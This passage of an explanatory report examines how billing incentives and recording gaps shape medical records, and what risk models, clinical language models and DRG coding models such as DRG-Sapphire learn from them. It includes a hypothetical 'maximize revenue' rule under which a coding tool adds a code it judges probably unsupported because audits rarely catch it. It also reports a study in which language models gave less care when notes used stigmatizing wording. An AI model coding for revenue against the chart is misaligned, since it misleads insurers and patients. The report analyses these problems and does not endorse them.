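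They looked for results in the diagnostic range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anemia. For anemia, this meant hemoglobin below 12 grams per deciliter in women or 13 in men. They counted a condition as recorded if the person had reported it at enrollment or if earlier records contained a diagnosis code. For diabetes and anemia, a relevant medication also counted. Many people still had no record of the condition:

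| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share with no earlier record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Cases found per 1,000 tests, model trained on records | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Cases found per 1,000 tests, model trained on blood results | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |
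| Fewer cases found by the model trained on records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Recording was also selective. The researchers could use information such as age and recent doctor visits to predict which people with disease-range results would have a recorded diagnosis. For diabetes, the share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the tenth of people predicted least likely to have one to 98% in the tenth predicted most likely. Some of this difference is circular, because people who already have a diabetes diagnosis see doctors more often. But a model trained on the records can learn the pattern whatever its cause.

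Among people with no earlier record of anemia, the share whose doctors recorded it within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth. It was 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Differences in how low their hemoglobin was did not explain these gaps. Under-recording therefore does not always affect disadvantaged patients most.

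The lower half of the table comes from an experiment in case finding, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. Jeong and colleagues trained one model to predict recorded diagnoses and another to predict disease-range blood results, using the same inputs for both. Each model then ranked people who had no recorded diagnosis and were not in its training data, and the researchers counted how many cases they would find by testing the top 10%. Finding one case of anemia would take 15 tests using the model trained on recorded diagnoses, 11 using the model trained on blood results, and 33 with random testing.

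Those results are for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anemia but none for kidney disease when it used all the inputs. The researchers think the model trained on blood results had too few kidney cases to learn from so many inputs. With fewer inputs, the kidney disease gap was 17%.

The 23% to 29% shortfall also overstates the effect of missing codes alone, because the two models were trained on different groups. The model trained on recorded diagnoses learned from all participants, while the model trained on blood results learned only from people without a recorded diagnosis, the group it would later rank. To change the label without changing the training group, the researchers trained another model on everyone, counting a person as positive if they had either a recorded diagnosis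 or a blood result in the disease range. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 8% to 20% fewer cases than this one.

One blood test can't establish a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably leave a borderline result uncoded. UK Biobank retested some participants a few years later. Among those whose first result was in the anemia range and who still had no recorded diagnosis, only 26% were still in that range. But borderline results don't seem to explain the gap between the models. When the researchers counted only hemoglobin below 11, the model trained on records found 48% fewer cases than the other model.

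The label also changed which people the models selected. For diabetes, the model trained on blood results selected 74% of non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the model trained on records. It found 89% of the unrecorded cases in that group, while the model trained on records found 32%. The results for white participants barely changed. Some of the difference may not be an improvement, since the blood marker for diabetes may run higher in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar.

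### How the choice of test changes the winner

Developers often train a model on today's records and check whether the people it flags receive a diagnosis later. A later diagnosis still depends on a doctor recording it, even though this test seems more demanding than checking against existing codes. The illness may also not be new. Among UK Biobank participants whose records first showed diabetes in the year after enrollment, 48% already had a test result in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

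Jeong and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing a model. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

One study compared gradient-boosting models for anemia that were trained on different labels. The model trained on blood results was best at detecting low hemoglobin at enrollment, with an AUROC of 0.71, and the model trained on diagnoses over the next five years was worst, with 0.63. The order reversed when the models were judged on predicting who would receive an anemia diagnosis within five years. The model trained on later diagnoses then scored 0.70, and the one trained on blood results scored 0.63. A developer with only the health records would have chosen the model that was worst at detecting low hemoglobin.

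For diabetes, by contrast, a model trained on later diagnoses found about as many cases as one trained on blood results, probably because British doctors record diabetes fairly quickly and completely. Later diagnoses can therefore be an acceptable label for one disease and a poor one for another.

The study measured recording in Britain, not US billing, and it did not test whether payment caused any of the gaps. It also does not estimate how many codes were unsupported, because someone with a recorded diagnosis and a normal blood result may have been treated successfully. We can learn little from its anemia results about new mothers like Ruth, since only 19 of the 7,600 people in the anemia group were pregnant or unsure whether they were. We can reasonably infer that a model trained on selectively recorded diagnoses in US records can also rank patients badly. The loss in ranking accuracy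 could be quite different where insurers pay for complete coding, and a surplus of codes could cause errors that this study could not detect.

### Access, testing and coding

A diagnosis usually reaches the record only if the patient sees a clinician, the clinician orders the right test, and somebody writes down and codes the result. If the test is accurate, the recording propensity is roughly the product of three probabilities:

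s = P(seen) × P(tested, if seen) × P(recorded, if tested)

If 80% of people with a disease see a doctor, 70% of those are tested for it, and 50% of those tested have the diagnosis coded, only 28% of cases get into the record. A documentation team that raises the coding rate to 90% brings the total to about 50%. Even perfect coding would leave out 44% of cases, because those patients were never tested.

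Paying for diagnoses mainly affects the last step, and it can add codes for people who don't have the disease. It can also affect the earlier steps, for example when a Medicare Advantage insurer sends a clinician to a member's home to look for unrecorded conditions. But some of the best-known failures of medical prediction models come from the first two steps and would occur even if nobody upcoded.

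Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer gave an early example in their 2017 paper *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They used hospital records to predict strokes among emergency department patients. An earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors, as a doctor would expect. So were an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis, which don't plausibly cause strokes. The model had partly learned who uses health care, because these four are more common in the records of people who readily seek care, and a stroke in such a person is more likely to lead to a hospital visit, a scan and a diagnosis.

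The second step, testing, causes problems because developers commonly treat untested patients as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) worked out when this harms one group more than another. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference between patients at equal risk. Undertesting can hide cases, whereas a low testing rate is not a problem in itself if the group is healthier.

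Their theoretical results show that undertesting need not make a model perform worse for the undertested group. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics, the model can't distinguish them and will perform equally well on both. The two-hospital model behaves this way when its inputs don't identify the hospital. Performance can differ between groups when their characteristics differ and clinicians undertest the group at higher risk. The model then underestimates that group's risk, doctors who follow it order fewer tests, and the next training data contains even fewer of the group's cases.

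The UK Biobank results help separate gaps in testing from gaps in coding. Between 85% and 97% of people with an unrecorded disease-range result, depending on the condition, had another test from their own doctor during the following years. Once one of those tests came back abnormal, 81% of people with diabetes-range results had the condition recorded within a year, compared with only 37% for kidney disease and 38% for anemia.

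Lack of access or testing can't explain the missing codes for the rest, because the practice already had the abnormal result. The doctor may have judged the result unimportant, or may have acted on it without coding it. In a US hospital, documentation staff would step in here, as they did when Carol's doctor wrote down a low hemoglobin but no diagnosis. We therefore expect payment to have the most influence on the coding of conditions like these, where results are often available and coding is optional in practice.

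### Spending as a substitute for illness

Two years after the stroke paper, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer were part of a team that examined a commercial algorithm affecting millions of US patients. Health systems used it to choose people with complex needs for extra help. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, and the health systems treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need.

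*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients who had the same score from a model that predicted spending on care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them at the same level of illness, so the model could predict spending accurately and still underestimate their need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

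Developers had practical reasons for predicting cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost efficiently summarizes a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

The bias the team found came from unequal access, so it is not a measure of upcoding. Billing can also distort a cost label. In the maternity ward example, the code for Ruth's anemia raised the hospital's payment by about 12% without changing her care. A model trained on insurers' payments would learn that patients like her cost more at hospitals that record the code. The 2019 study did not measure this effect.

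The outcome used to score such an algorithm can change how it is judged. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) later examined whether the algorithm could be made fairer without losing accuracy. When the analysis measured both accuracy and fairness by patients' health, it found that this was possible, but when it measured accuracy by how well the algorithm predicted costs, the test no longer showed this. That doesn't prove improvement impossible, but a developer who looked only at cost predictions would have had less reason to change the algorithm.

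Chen and colleagues suggest that developers who want to predict patients' need should use a label other than spending, such as the number of chronic diseases. Spending depends on access to care, but the disease count usually comes from recorded diagnoses, so it could depend more on coding. In Medicare Advantage, members of an insurer that searches charts thoroughly for diagnoses would appear to need more help than equally sick members of one that doesn't.

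### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large vendor of health record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The training label for Epic's sepsis prediction model came partly from bills. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. A summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart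 and lung institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care. The two accounts are consistent if Epic used bills to identify sepsis cases and treatment to determine when they started.

Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, identifying sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of by billing codes. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays.

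Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false alarms, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more cases of sepsis, and it would not change the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Singh attributed the disagreement to the definition of sepsis and did not accuse Epic of a calculation error.

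The timing of the label may have been a bigger problem than the billing codes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan and varied which of the model's predictions they counted:

- Counting every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- Counting only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
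- Counting only predictions from before clinicians had also ordered any relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had begun treatment. Early predictions also rely on less information, which probably accounts for some of the decline. Still, a warning system is most useful before the doctor has noticed the problem, and at that point this model did not help rank patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the median warning in two county emergency departments in Texas came zero minutes before sepsis.

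The Epic sepsis model's results varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. Differences in billing habits, patients and treatment could all contribute to this variation. None of these studies retrained the model on a clinical label while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much of its poor performance came from billing.

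Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, replacing the billing-based label with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Epic also switched to gradient boosting and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 stays and emergency visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Because Epic changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to the new label alone.

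Epic's new label no longer depends on billing, but it still depends on which patients clinicians choose to test and treat. In Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats therefore counts as not having sepsis, both in training and in any evaluation that uses the same definition.

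The definition of sepsis also affects how many cases there are to find. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits and stays in one Massachusetts health system. Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases, the CDC's surveillance definition 3,881, and a definition based on Medicare's quality measure 2,366. The same predictions had AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 under these definitions, respectively. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The original model's AUROC fell by about as much at Michigan, from 0.62 to 0.47, though the hospitals and definitions differ. The second version started higher and still ranked patients much better than chance after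 the drop.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

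## How billing shapes clinical notes, and what language models take from them

Diagnosis codes make up a small part of a health record. Most of it is text, and a language model can pick up wording that clinicians chose for billing even if it is never trained to predict billing codes.

### How payment gets into the wording

Until 2021, the fee for a US outpatient visit depended partly on how thoroughly the doctor documented the history of the illness, the physical examination, and the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body. Templates made these sections quick to fill in by inserting headings and standard sentences into the note. They can also pull in lab results or medication lists.

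Some standard sentences in clinical notes exist mainly to support a bill or protect the doctor legally. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2023) gives examples drawn from about 4 million intensive care notes. In one, a senior doctor attests to having been "physically present with the ICU Resident for key portions of the services provided". Medicare generally pays a teaching doctor for such a visit only if the doctor took part in its key portion. Another reads "Total time spent on patient care 60 minutes", and doctors bill critical care by time. Both statements may be true, but a reader learns little from them about how the patient is doing.

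A template can also add text in response to a diagnosis. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion* describes a family medicine clinic's template that checks whether the visit's diagnoses include "annual physical examination" and, if so, inserts a passage about preventive care. This reverses the usual order, because the doctor enters the diagnosis first and the software then adds the matching text. The clinic wanted fewer preventive visits to be billed as ordinary E/M visits.

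Doctors also copy earlier notes forward and edit them, mostly to save time. A diagnosis can remain in the copied text after the illness has resolved, and a coder or an insurer's chart reviewer may then find it.

Queries from a hospital's documentation staff, like the one that led to Carol's anemia diagnosis, affect the wording more directly. In a neutral query, staff would list her blood counts and treatment and ask what diagnosis, if any, these represented. In a leading one, they would suggest "acute blood loss anemia" and ask the doctor to agree. On-screen prompts like the one in Dee's case can have the same effect without a staff member sending the question. Queries can therefore make a billable phrase more common in the charts where it increases payment.

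### How long and repetitive notes have become

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, measured 2.7 million notes from a medical center in Oregon. Median note length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. For notes they could compare with the same author's previous note on the same patient, the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

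They could also trace the source of the text in notes from the later years. In 2018, clinicians had typed an average of 29% of each note, copied 15% and inserted 56% from templates. Copying is more common in hospital notes. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, cite a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which clinicians had written 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

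Notes for level 4 visits in Oregon were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after adjusting for the year, the note author's experience and whether the patient was new. Doctors may write more to justify a higher fee, or complicated patients may need longer notes, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The largest count of duplicated text comes from *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). The researchers searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. The share rose from 33% in notes written in 2015 to 54% in those from 2020.

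Steinkamp and colleagues mainly blame the design of the software, which requires a new document for every visit and every author. If a patient's kidney disease is still relevant, the easiest way to keep it visible is to copy it into today's note. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, which fits this explanation. Billing and legal requirements may add to the repetition, but a hospital that didn't bill would still have a lot of it if it used the same software.

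Comparisons between countries are stronger evidence that US rules influence notes. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports that doctors who had helped install Epic's record software in several countries found US notes to be, on average, four times as long as those elsewhere. The software came from one vendor, so its basic design probably doesn't explain the difference. The doctors blamed text written for compliance and reimbursement. A later comparison of 348 US health systems with 23 abroad found that automated tools, such as templates and copying, produced 77.5% of note text in the US and 60.8% elsewhere (ACEP Now, *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries*). Malpractice law and local habits also differ between countries, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the extra text is due to payment.

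### What happened when the visit rules changed

On January 1, 2021, CMS stopped counting the history, the examination and the review of systems toward the billing level of an outpatient visit. Doctors now choose the level by the complexity of their medical decisions or by the time they spend. If the old rules kept notes long, we might expect notes to get shorter after the change.

Billing changed almost immediately, but note length barely changed. Across 389 organizations using Epic's software, the share of visits billed at level 5, the highest, rose to 10.1% between fall 2020 and spring 2021, a relative increase of 23%. In *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, Apathy (2022) interprets the fast shift in visit levels as a sign that organizations knew about the new policy. Ignorance of the rules therefore probably doesn't explain why the notes stayed the same.

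Notes still hadn't become shorter on average two years later. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by Epic of 1.7 billion outpatient notes, found that the average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, although clinicians spent 11% less time writing each one. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, and organizations that cut back on templates and copying tended to have shorter notes. Among doctors who wrote less, Apathy likewise attributes 55% to 64% of the reduction to shorter templates and another 27% to less copying.

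The content of notes may have changed more than their length. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 84% said they now spent less time and effort on the review of systems, and 27% said they spent more on the assessment and plan, where a doctor explains what is wrong and what to do about it. The doctors also rated the purpose of their documentation on a scale from 1 (mostly billing) to 10 (mostly patient care). Among the 56 who replied both before and after the change, the average rating rose from 5.7 to 6.3. The median time spent on documentation fell by only about a minute per visit. The sample was small and came from one institution, which had trained its doctors in the new rules.

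The old rules may have lengthened notes even though the average note did not get shorter after the rules changed. A template written to satisfy a rule can stay in use after the rule is gone. One of the researchers behind the early comparison suggested through Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that doctors may need more time to change long-standing writing habits. Doctors also still have legal reasons to write long notes, and the incentives from DRGs and risk scores did not change.

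So developers can't assume that notes from after 2021 are free of the old visit rules. Doctors were also billing higher visit levels with notes of about the same length, so a model trained on records from both periods would learn a mixture of two relationships between notes and visit levels. Emergency departments went through the same rule change in 2023, as *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes, so the date of the change differs between parts of a hospital.

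### What a model learns from predicting the next word

At each position in a note, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = − Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token that actually came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text.

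If half of the training notes about women with Ruth's blood counts contain the phrase "acute blood loss anemia", a well-trained model would give the phrase a probability of about 50% in the next such note. If a documentation team had persuaded doctors to use the phrase in 90% of the notes, the probability would be about 90%, even though the women had lost no more blood.

The model can also learn habits that belong to one hospital. Let h stand for the hospital. If the hospital and the patient's findings are enough to determine how likely the phrase is, then

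P(phrase | findings, text so far) = Σₕ P(h | findings, text so far) × P(phrase | findings, h)

Suppose hospital A uses the billable phrase for 90% of these women and hospital B for 30%, and the training data contains equal numbers of them from each. If nothing in a note indicates the hospital, the model predicts the phrase with a probability of 60%. Now suppose the note opens with a template heading that carries no information about the patient's blood but appears in 45% of A's notes and 5% of B's. The chance that the note came from A rises to 90%, and the probability of the phrase rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

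The same calculation applies to insurers. Text from a home health risk assessment, for example, probably indicates that the patient is a Medicare Advantage member, and such members tend to have more recorded diagnoses. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned on one institution's records can perform much worse at another. This may be because the models learn local documentation habits, but hospitals also differ in their patients and treatments.

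Wording that supports a higher severity works in a similar way. Crespin and colleagues found that hospitals coded heart failure as "acute on chronic diastolic" far more often in 2019 than in 2016. Coders need matching words in the chart, so a model trained on the later notes would presumably produce the phrase more often too.

Some models train on coded events instead of words. Each record is a sequence such as "delivery, low hemoglobin, D62, iron tablets", and the model predicts the next entry. It can learn that D62 often follows a low hemoglobin, and what usually follows D62. If a diagnosis appears only in a health risk assessment, the model would learn to expect no treatment after it. That expectation could match the record and still be a poor guide to the disease.

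Repetition also makes clinical text easy to predict. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found that the entropy of clinical text, a measure of how uncertain the next word is, was between a third and two-thirds that of general text. A model can reach a low loss on clinical notes partly by learning templates and copied passages, so a low loss is weak evidence that it has learned medicine.

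### What happens when researchers remove the repetition

If repeated text carried much information, models should get worse without it. Cahoon and colleagues tested this with TRACE, a program that uses the record software's logs to find text that came from a template or an earlier note. It deletes the template text and keeps the first copy of anything repeated. In the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, it removed 47.3% of all text.

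One test was to predict postpartum hemorrhage from notes written before the birth, using 42,130 deliveries. The label was a measured blood loss of at least a liter within 24 hours, or a transfusion if nobody had recorded the loss, so it did not depend on a billing code. The AUROC was 0.747 with the original notes and 0.751 with the shortened ones. Results for predicting hospital readmission and for extracting facts from charts also barely changed.

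Landi and colleagues deleted all the duplicates they could find in the training text, which cut the number of tokens by 41%. A model trained further on the remaining text did no worse at identifying patients' smoking status from their notes. In a separate test, they removed only the repetition within notes and the standard sentences with no clinical content, such as the attestations about residents. This cut just 1.6% of the tokens, and about a third of that was repetition within notes. Their software missed about a fifth of the standard sentences in testing, so the true share is somewhat higher but still small.

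Obvious billing boilerplate is therefore a minor part of what a model reads. Most of the repeated text has clinical content, and removing the repeats does not change the wording. If Dee's chart contains "acute blood loss anemia" five times, a program that deletes duplicates still leaves the phrase in once.

Repeated text can still harm a model's performance. *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* reports that adding duplicate notes to a patient's record could turn a model's correct predictions into wrong ones. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ventilator settings every four hours, with a reward for better blood oxygen and a penalty for aggressive settings. Models that received new and repeated text separately scored better than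 models that received the raw notes. The scores are estimates from past patients' records, as nobody used the models to treat anyone.

Repetition matters more here than in Cahoon and colleagues' tests, probably because a doctor adjusting a ventilator needs to know what has changed since the last decision, whereas a forecast of readmission can draw on the whole stay. All of these experiments changed how often a piece of text appeared, but none compared notes written under different payment incentives, so we can't use them to measure how much those incentives affect a model.

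### NYUTron and the prediction of insurance denials

NYUTron, a model from the NYU Langone hospital system in New York, is an early case in which payment was an explicit target. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They trained it on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, written between 2011 and 2020. It had 109 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. It learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it was not built to draft notes. But filling in a hidden diagnosis teaches a model much the same associations as predicting the next word.

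The researchers then fine-tuned separate versions to predict readmission within 30 days, death in the hospital, length of stay, a score for the patient's other illnesses, and whether the insurer would initially deny the claim. The denial model used notes available at admission and reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above that of a comparison model that used items from the claim form, including the patient's age and insurer.

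The notes evidently contained information about payment that those items lacked. Some of it could be billing language, such as wording that insurers tend to accept. But insurers also deny claims because they consider an admission medically unnecessary, and a note that describes a mildly ill patient would help predict such a denial. Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate billing language from information about how ill the patient was.

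NYUTron predicted claim denials, but it had no reward for getting claims paid. A hospital could still use such a model to flag claims for correction. If staff then kept rewording notes until the predicted risk of denial fell, the model's predictions would start to shape the records.

In tests at two NYU hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn, models predicted readmission better at each hospital when researchers had fine-tuned them on that hospital's own notes. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, NYUTron did better at NYU than a model pretrained on notes from Florida, but this advantage disappeared with more examples. Patterns learned from the pretraining text may therefore persist most where a developer has little local data.

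NYUTron read at most 512 tokens of a note, according to *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes*. The median note in that study was 1,019 tokens long. The plan usually comes at the end of a note, so a long template at the top could also push the plan past the 512-token limit.

Newer models can read far more text and answer questions in words. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on MIMIC-III, a public collection that includes about 2 million notes on 46,000 patients. The researchers put each patient's notes in order, generated questions about what would happen next, and took the answers from later in the record. The model gives a probability for each outcome from only what clinicians had written by then.

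The answer to a question about whether a patient will develop a condition can depend on whether a clinician later wrote that condition in the notes. Diagnosis codes have the same labeling problem. The notes come from the critical care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, a period that includes Medicare's 2007 reform of which diagnoses count as complications. A model released in 2026 can therefore learn documentation habits formed under payment rules from two decades earlier.

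### Stigmatizing language as the nearest measured analogue

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how models respond to another kind of loaded wording in notes, stigmatizing language. They wrote short case descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then made versions with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, such as "is insisting that his pain is" in place of a plain report of the pain. They kept vital signs, test results and other clinical facts the same.

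Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose treatments for these patients from a list of four options. With the stigmatizing wording, all nine chose less intensive care overall. A single phrase measurably changed their choices, and more phrases changed them further. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, age or gender. Letting the models reason longer reduced the effect but did not remove it, and asking them to rewrite the case neutrally first worked less well.

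Billing language could plausibly have an effect too, since it also changes how a note describes the same findings. Billing language and stigmatizing language sometimes overlap. Huang and colleagues list "morbidly obese" as a stigmatizing term, and morbid obesity is the diagnosis that raised the insurer's payment in KFF's example. Huang and colleagues did not test that term separately, so we can't say what effect it has on its own.

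Huang and colleagues put the stigmatizing language in the prompt and did not change the models' training data. They showed that models react to loaded wording, which matters for any product that reads existing charts, but they did not show where the reaction came from. They describe the models as inheriting human biases, and that may be right, but a model could also treat "noncompliant" as information about whether a treatment is likely to work. Billing language might also have the opposite effect, since a phrase that makes a patient sound sicker could lead a model to recommend more care.

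The claim that billing incentives in the training text affect the advice a model later gives is an inference. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on notes about the same patients, one on notes written under a rule that pays for a diagnosis and the other on notes written without that rule, and then compare the copies' advice on the same new cases.

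## Models trained to assign billing codes

A language model trained on clinical notes may pick up billing language as a by-product, but a coding model is trained to produce the codes or payment category that go on the bill. Whether a coding model favors higher payment depends largely on where its developer gets the correct answers used in training. Some developers take them from past bills, and others have an expert or another model read the chart.

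### Learning to match past DRGs

DRG-Sapphire is a language model that reads a summary of a hospital stay and assigns the DRG. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Illinois built it from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They used 236,192 cases for training and 26,244 for testing, all from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III collection from the same Boston hospital. They gave the model only the "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay, and treated the DRG the hospital had billed as the correct answer.

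The researchers used 90% of the training cases for supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They wanted each example to include an explanation, but the records had none, so they gave the original Qwen model each summary with its billed DRG and asked it to explain the choice, telling it to "assume you don't know the right DRG code yet". An expert who inspected the explanations found that they followed a sensible order but often got facts wrong, such as whether a condition counts as a CC or an MCC. Because the model was given the billed DRG before it wrote each explanation, it would have justified an inflated DRG as readily as an accurate one.

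The other 10% of cases went to reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each summary, and a formula scored them:

- 2 points for the billed DRG
- 0 points for any other real DRG
- −1.5 points for a DRG that does not exist
- −2 points for an answer in the wrong format

The training method then compares each answer's score r with the scores of all eight:

A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

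Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from their scores.

The researchers also tried giving partial credit for the right principal diagnosis or the right CC/MCC status. In trials on a fifth of the data, partial credit gave about 38% accuracy, compared with 40% for the all-or-nothing reward, so they kept the all-or-nothing reward for the final model.

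DRG-Sapphire assigned the billed DRG in 54.8% of test cases, compared with 53.9% for its predecessor, DRG-LLaMA, which doesn't explain its choices. No published 2026 model appears to do better on the same test. DRG-Sapphire matched the principal diagnosis in 64.4% of cases and the CC/MCC status in 59.9%.

The remaining 45% of cases are not all mistakes by the model. The summary may leave out something the coder found elsewhere in the chart, or the coder may have been wrong. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in the MIMIC collections, where the codes cover a patient's whole stay but the notes may not, so it is hard to tell from a note whether a code is justified.

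The model's explanations can't settle these cases either. During training, the model drifted toward naming the DRG first and explaining it afterwards. When the researchers pushed it to reason first, accuracy in the small trials fell from 38.5% to 35.5%. In one published example, the model justified the top severity level for a liver operation by citing a bile duct procedure, stents and complications after surgery. That level requires a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), which must be a diagnosis, not a procedure. Across 30 cases, four physicians who work on DRG projects still gave the explanations a median of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. They were rating the model's account of the DRG rules and were not asked to audit the original bills.

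The reward used to train DRG-Sapphire depends on agreement with past billing and includes no prices. If the hospital billed a DRG with a complication or comorbidity (CC), the model scores zero for naming either the better-paid DRG with a major complication or comorbidity (MCC) or the lower-paid DRG with neither. Payment can still influence the model through the coders whose decisions it copies, and the model would copy their omissions too.

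### Three rules for the same chart

Suppose a fifth woman on Ruth's maternity ward, Erin, had a drop in hemoglobin from 12.1 to 9.9. Her doctor wrote "acute blood loss anemia" and ordered one more blood count but no treatment. Careful reviewers would find the anemia code supported in 30% of charts like hers. The hospital's coders have billed it in 60% of them.

The code adds $2,000 to what Erin's private insurer pays. The insurer audits 5% of such claims, and an unsupported code costs the hospital $4,000 if an audit catches it. (These numbers are invented, and the $2,000 is well above the $581 that the code added in Ruth's case.) A coding tool could follow any of three rules:

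- **Follow the chart.** The code is more likely to be wrong than right, so the tool leaves it out. This assumes that a false code and a missing one are equally bad.
- **Imitate past bills.** Coders usually billed the code for patients like Erin, so the tool adds it.
- **Maximize revenue.** The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.05 × $4,000 = $140, far less than the $2,000 gain, so the tool adds the code.

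More generally, the revenue rule adds a code whenever
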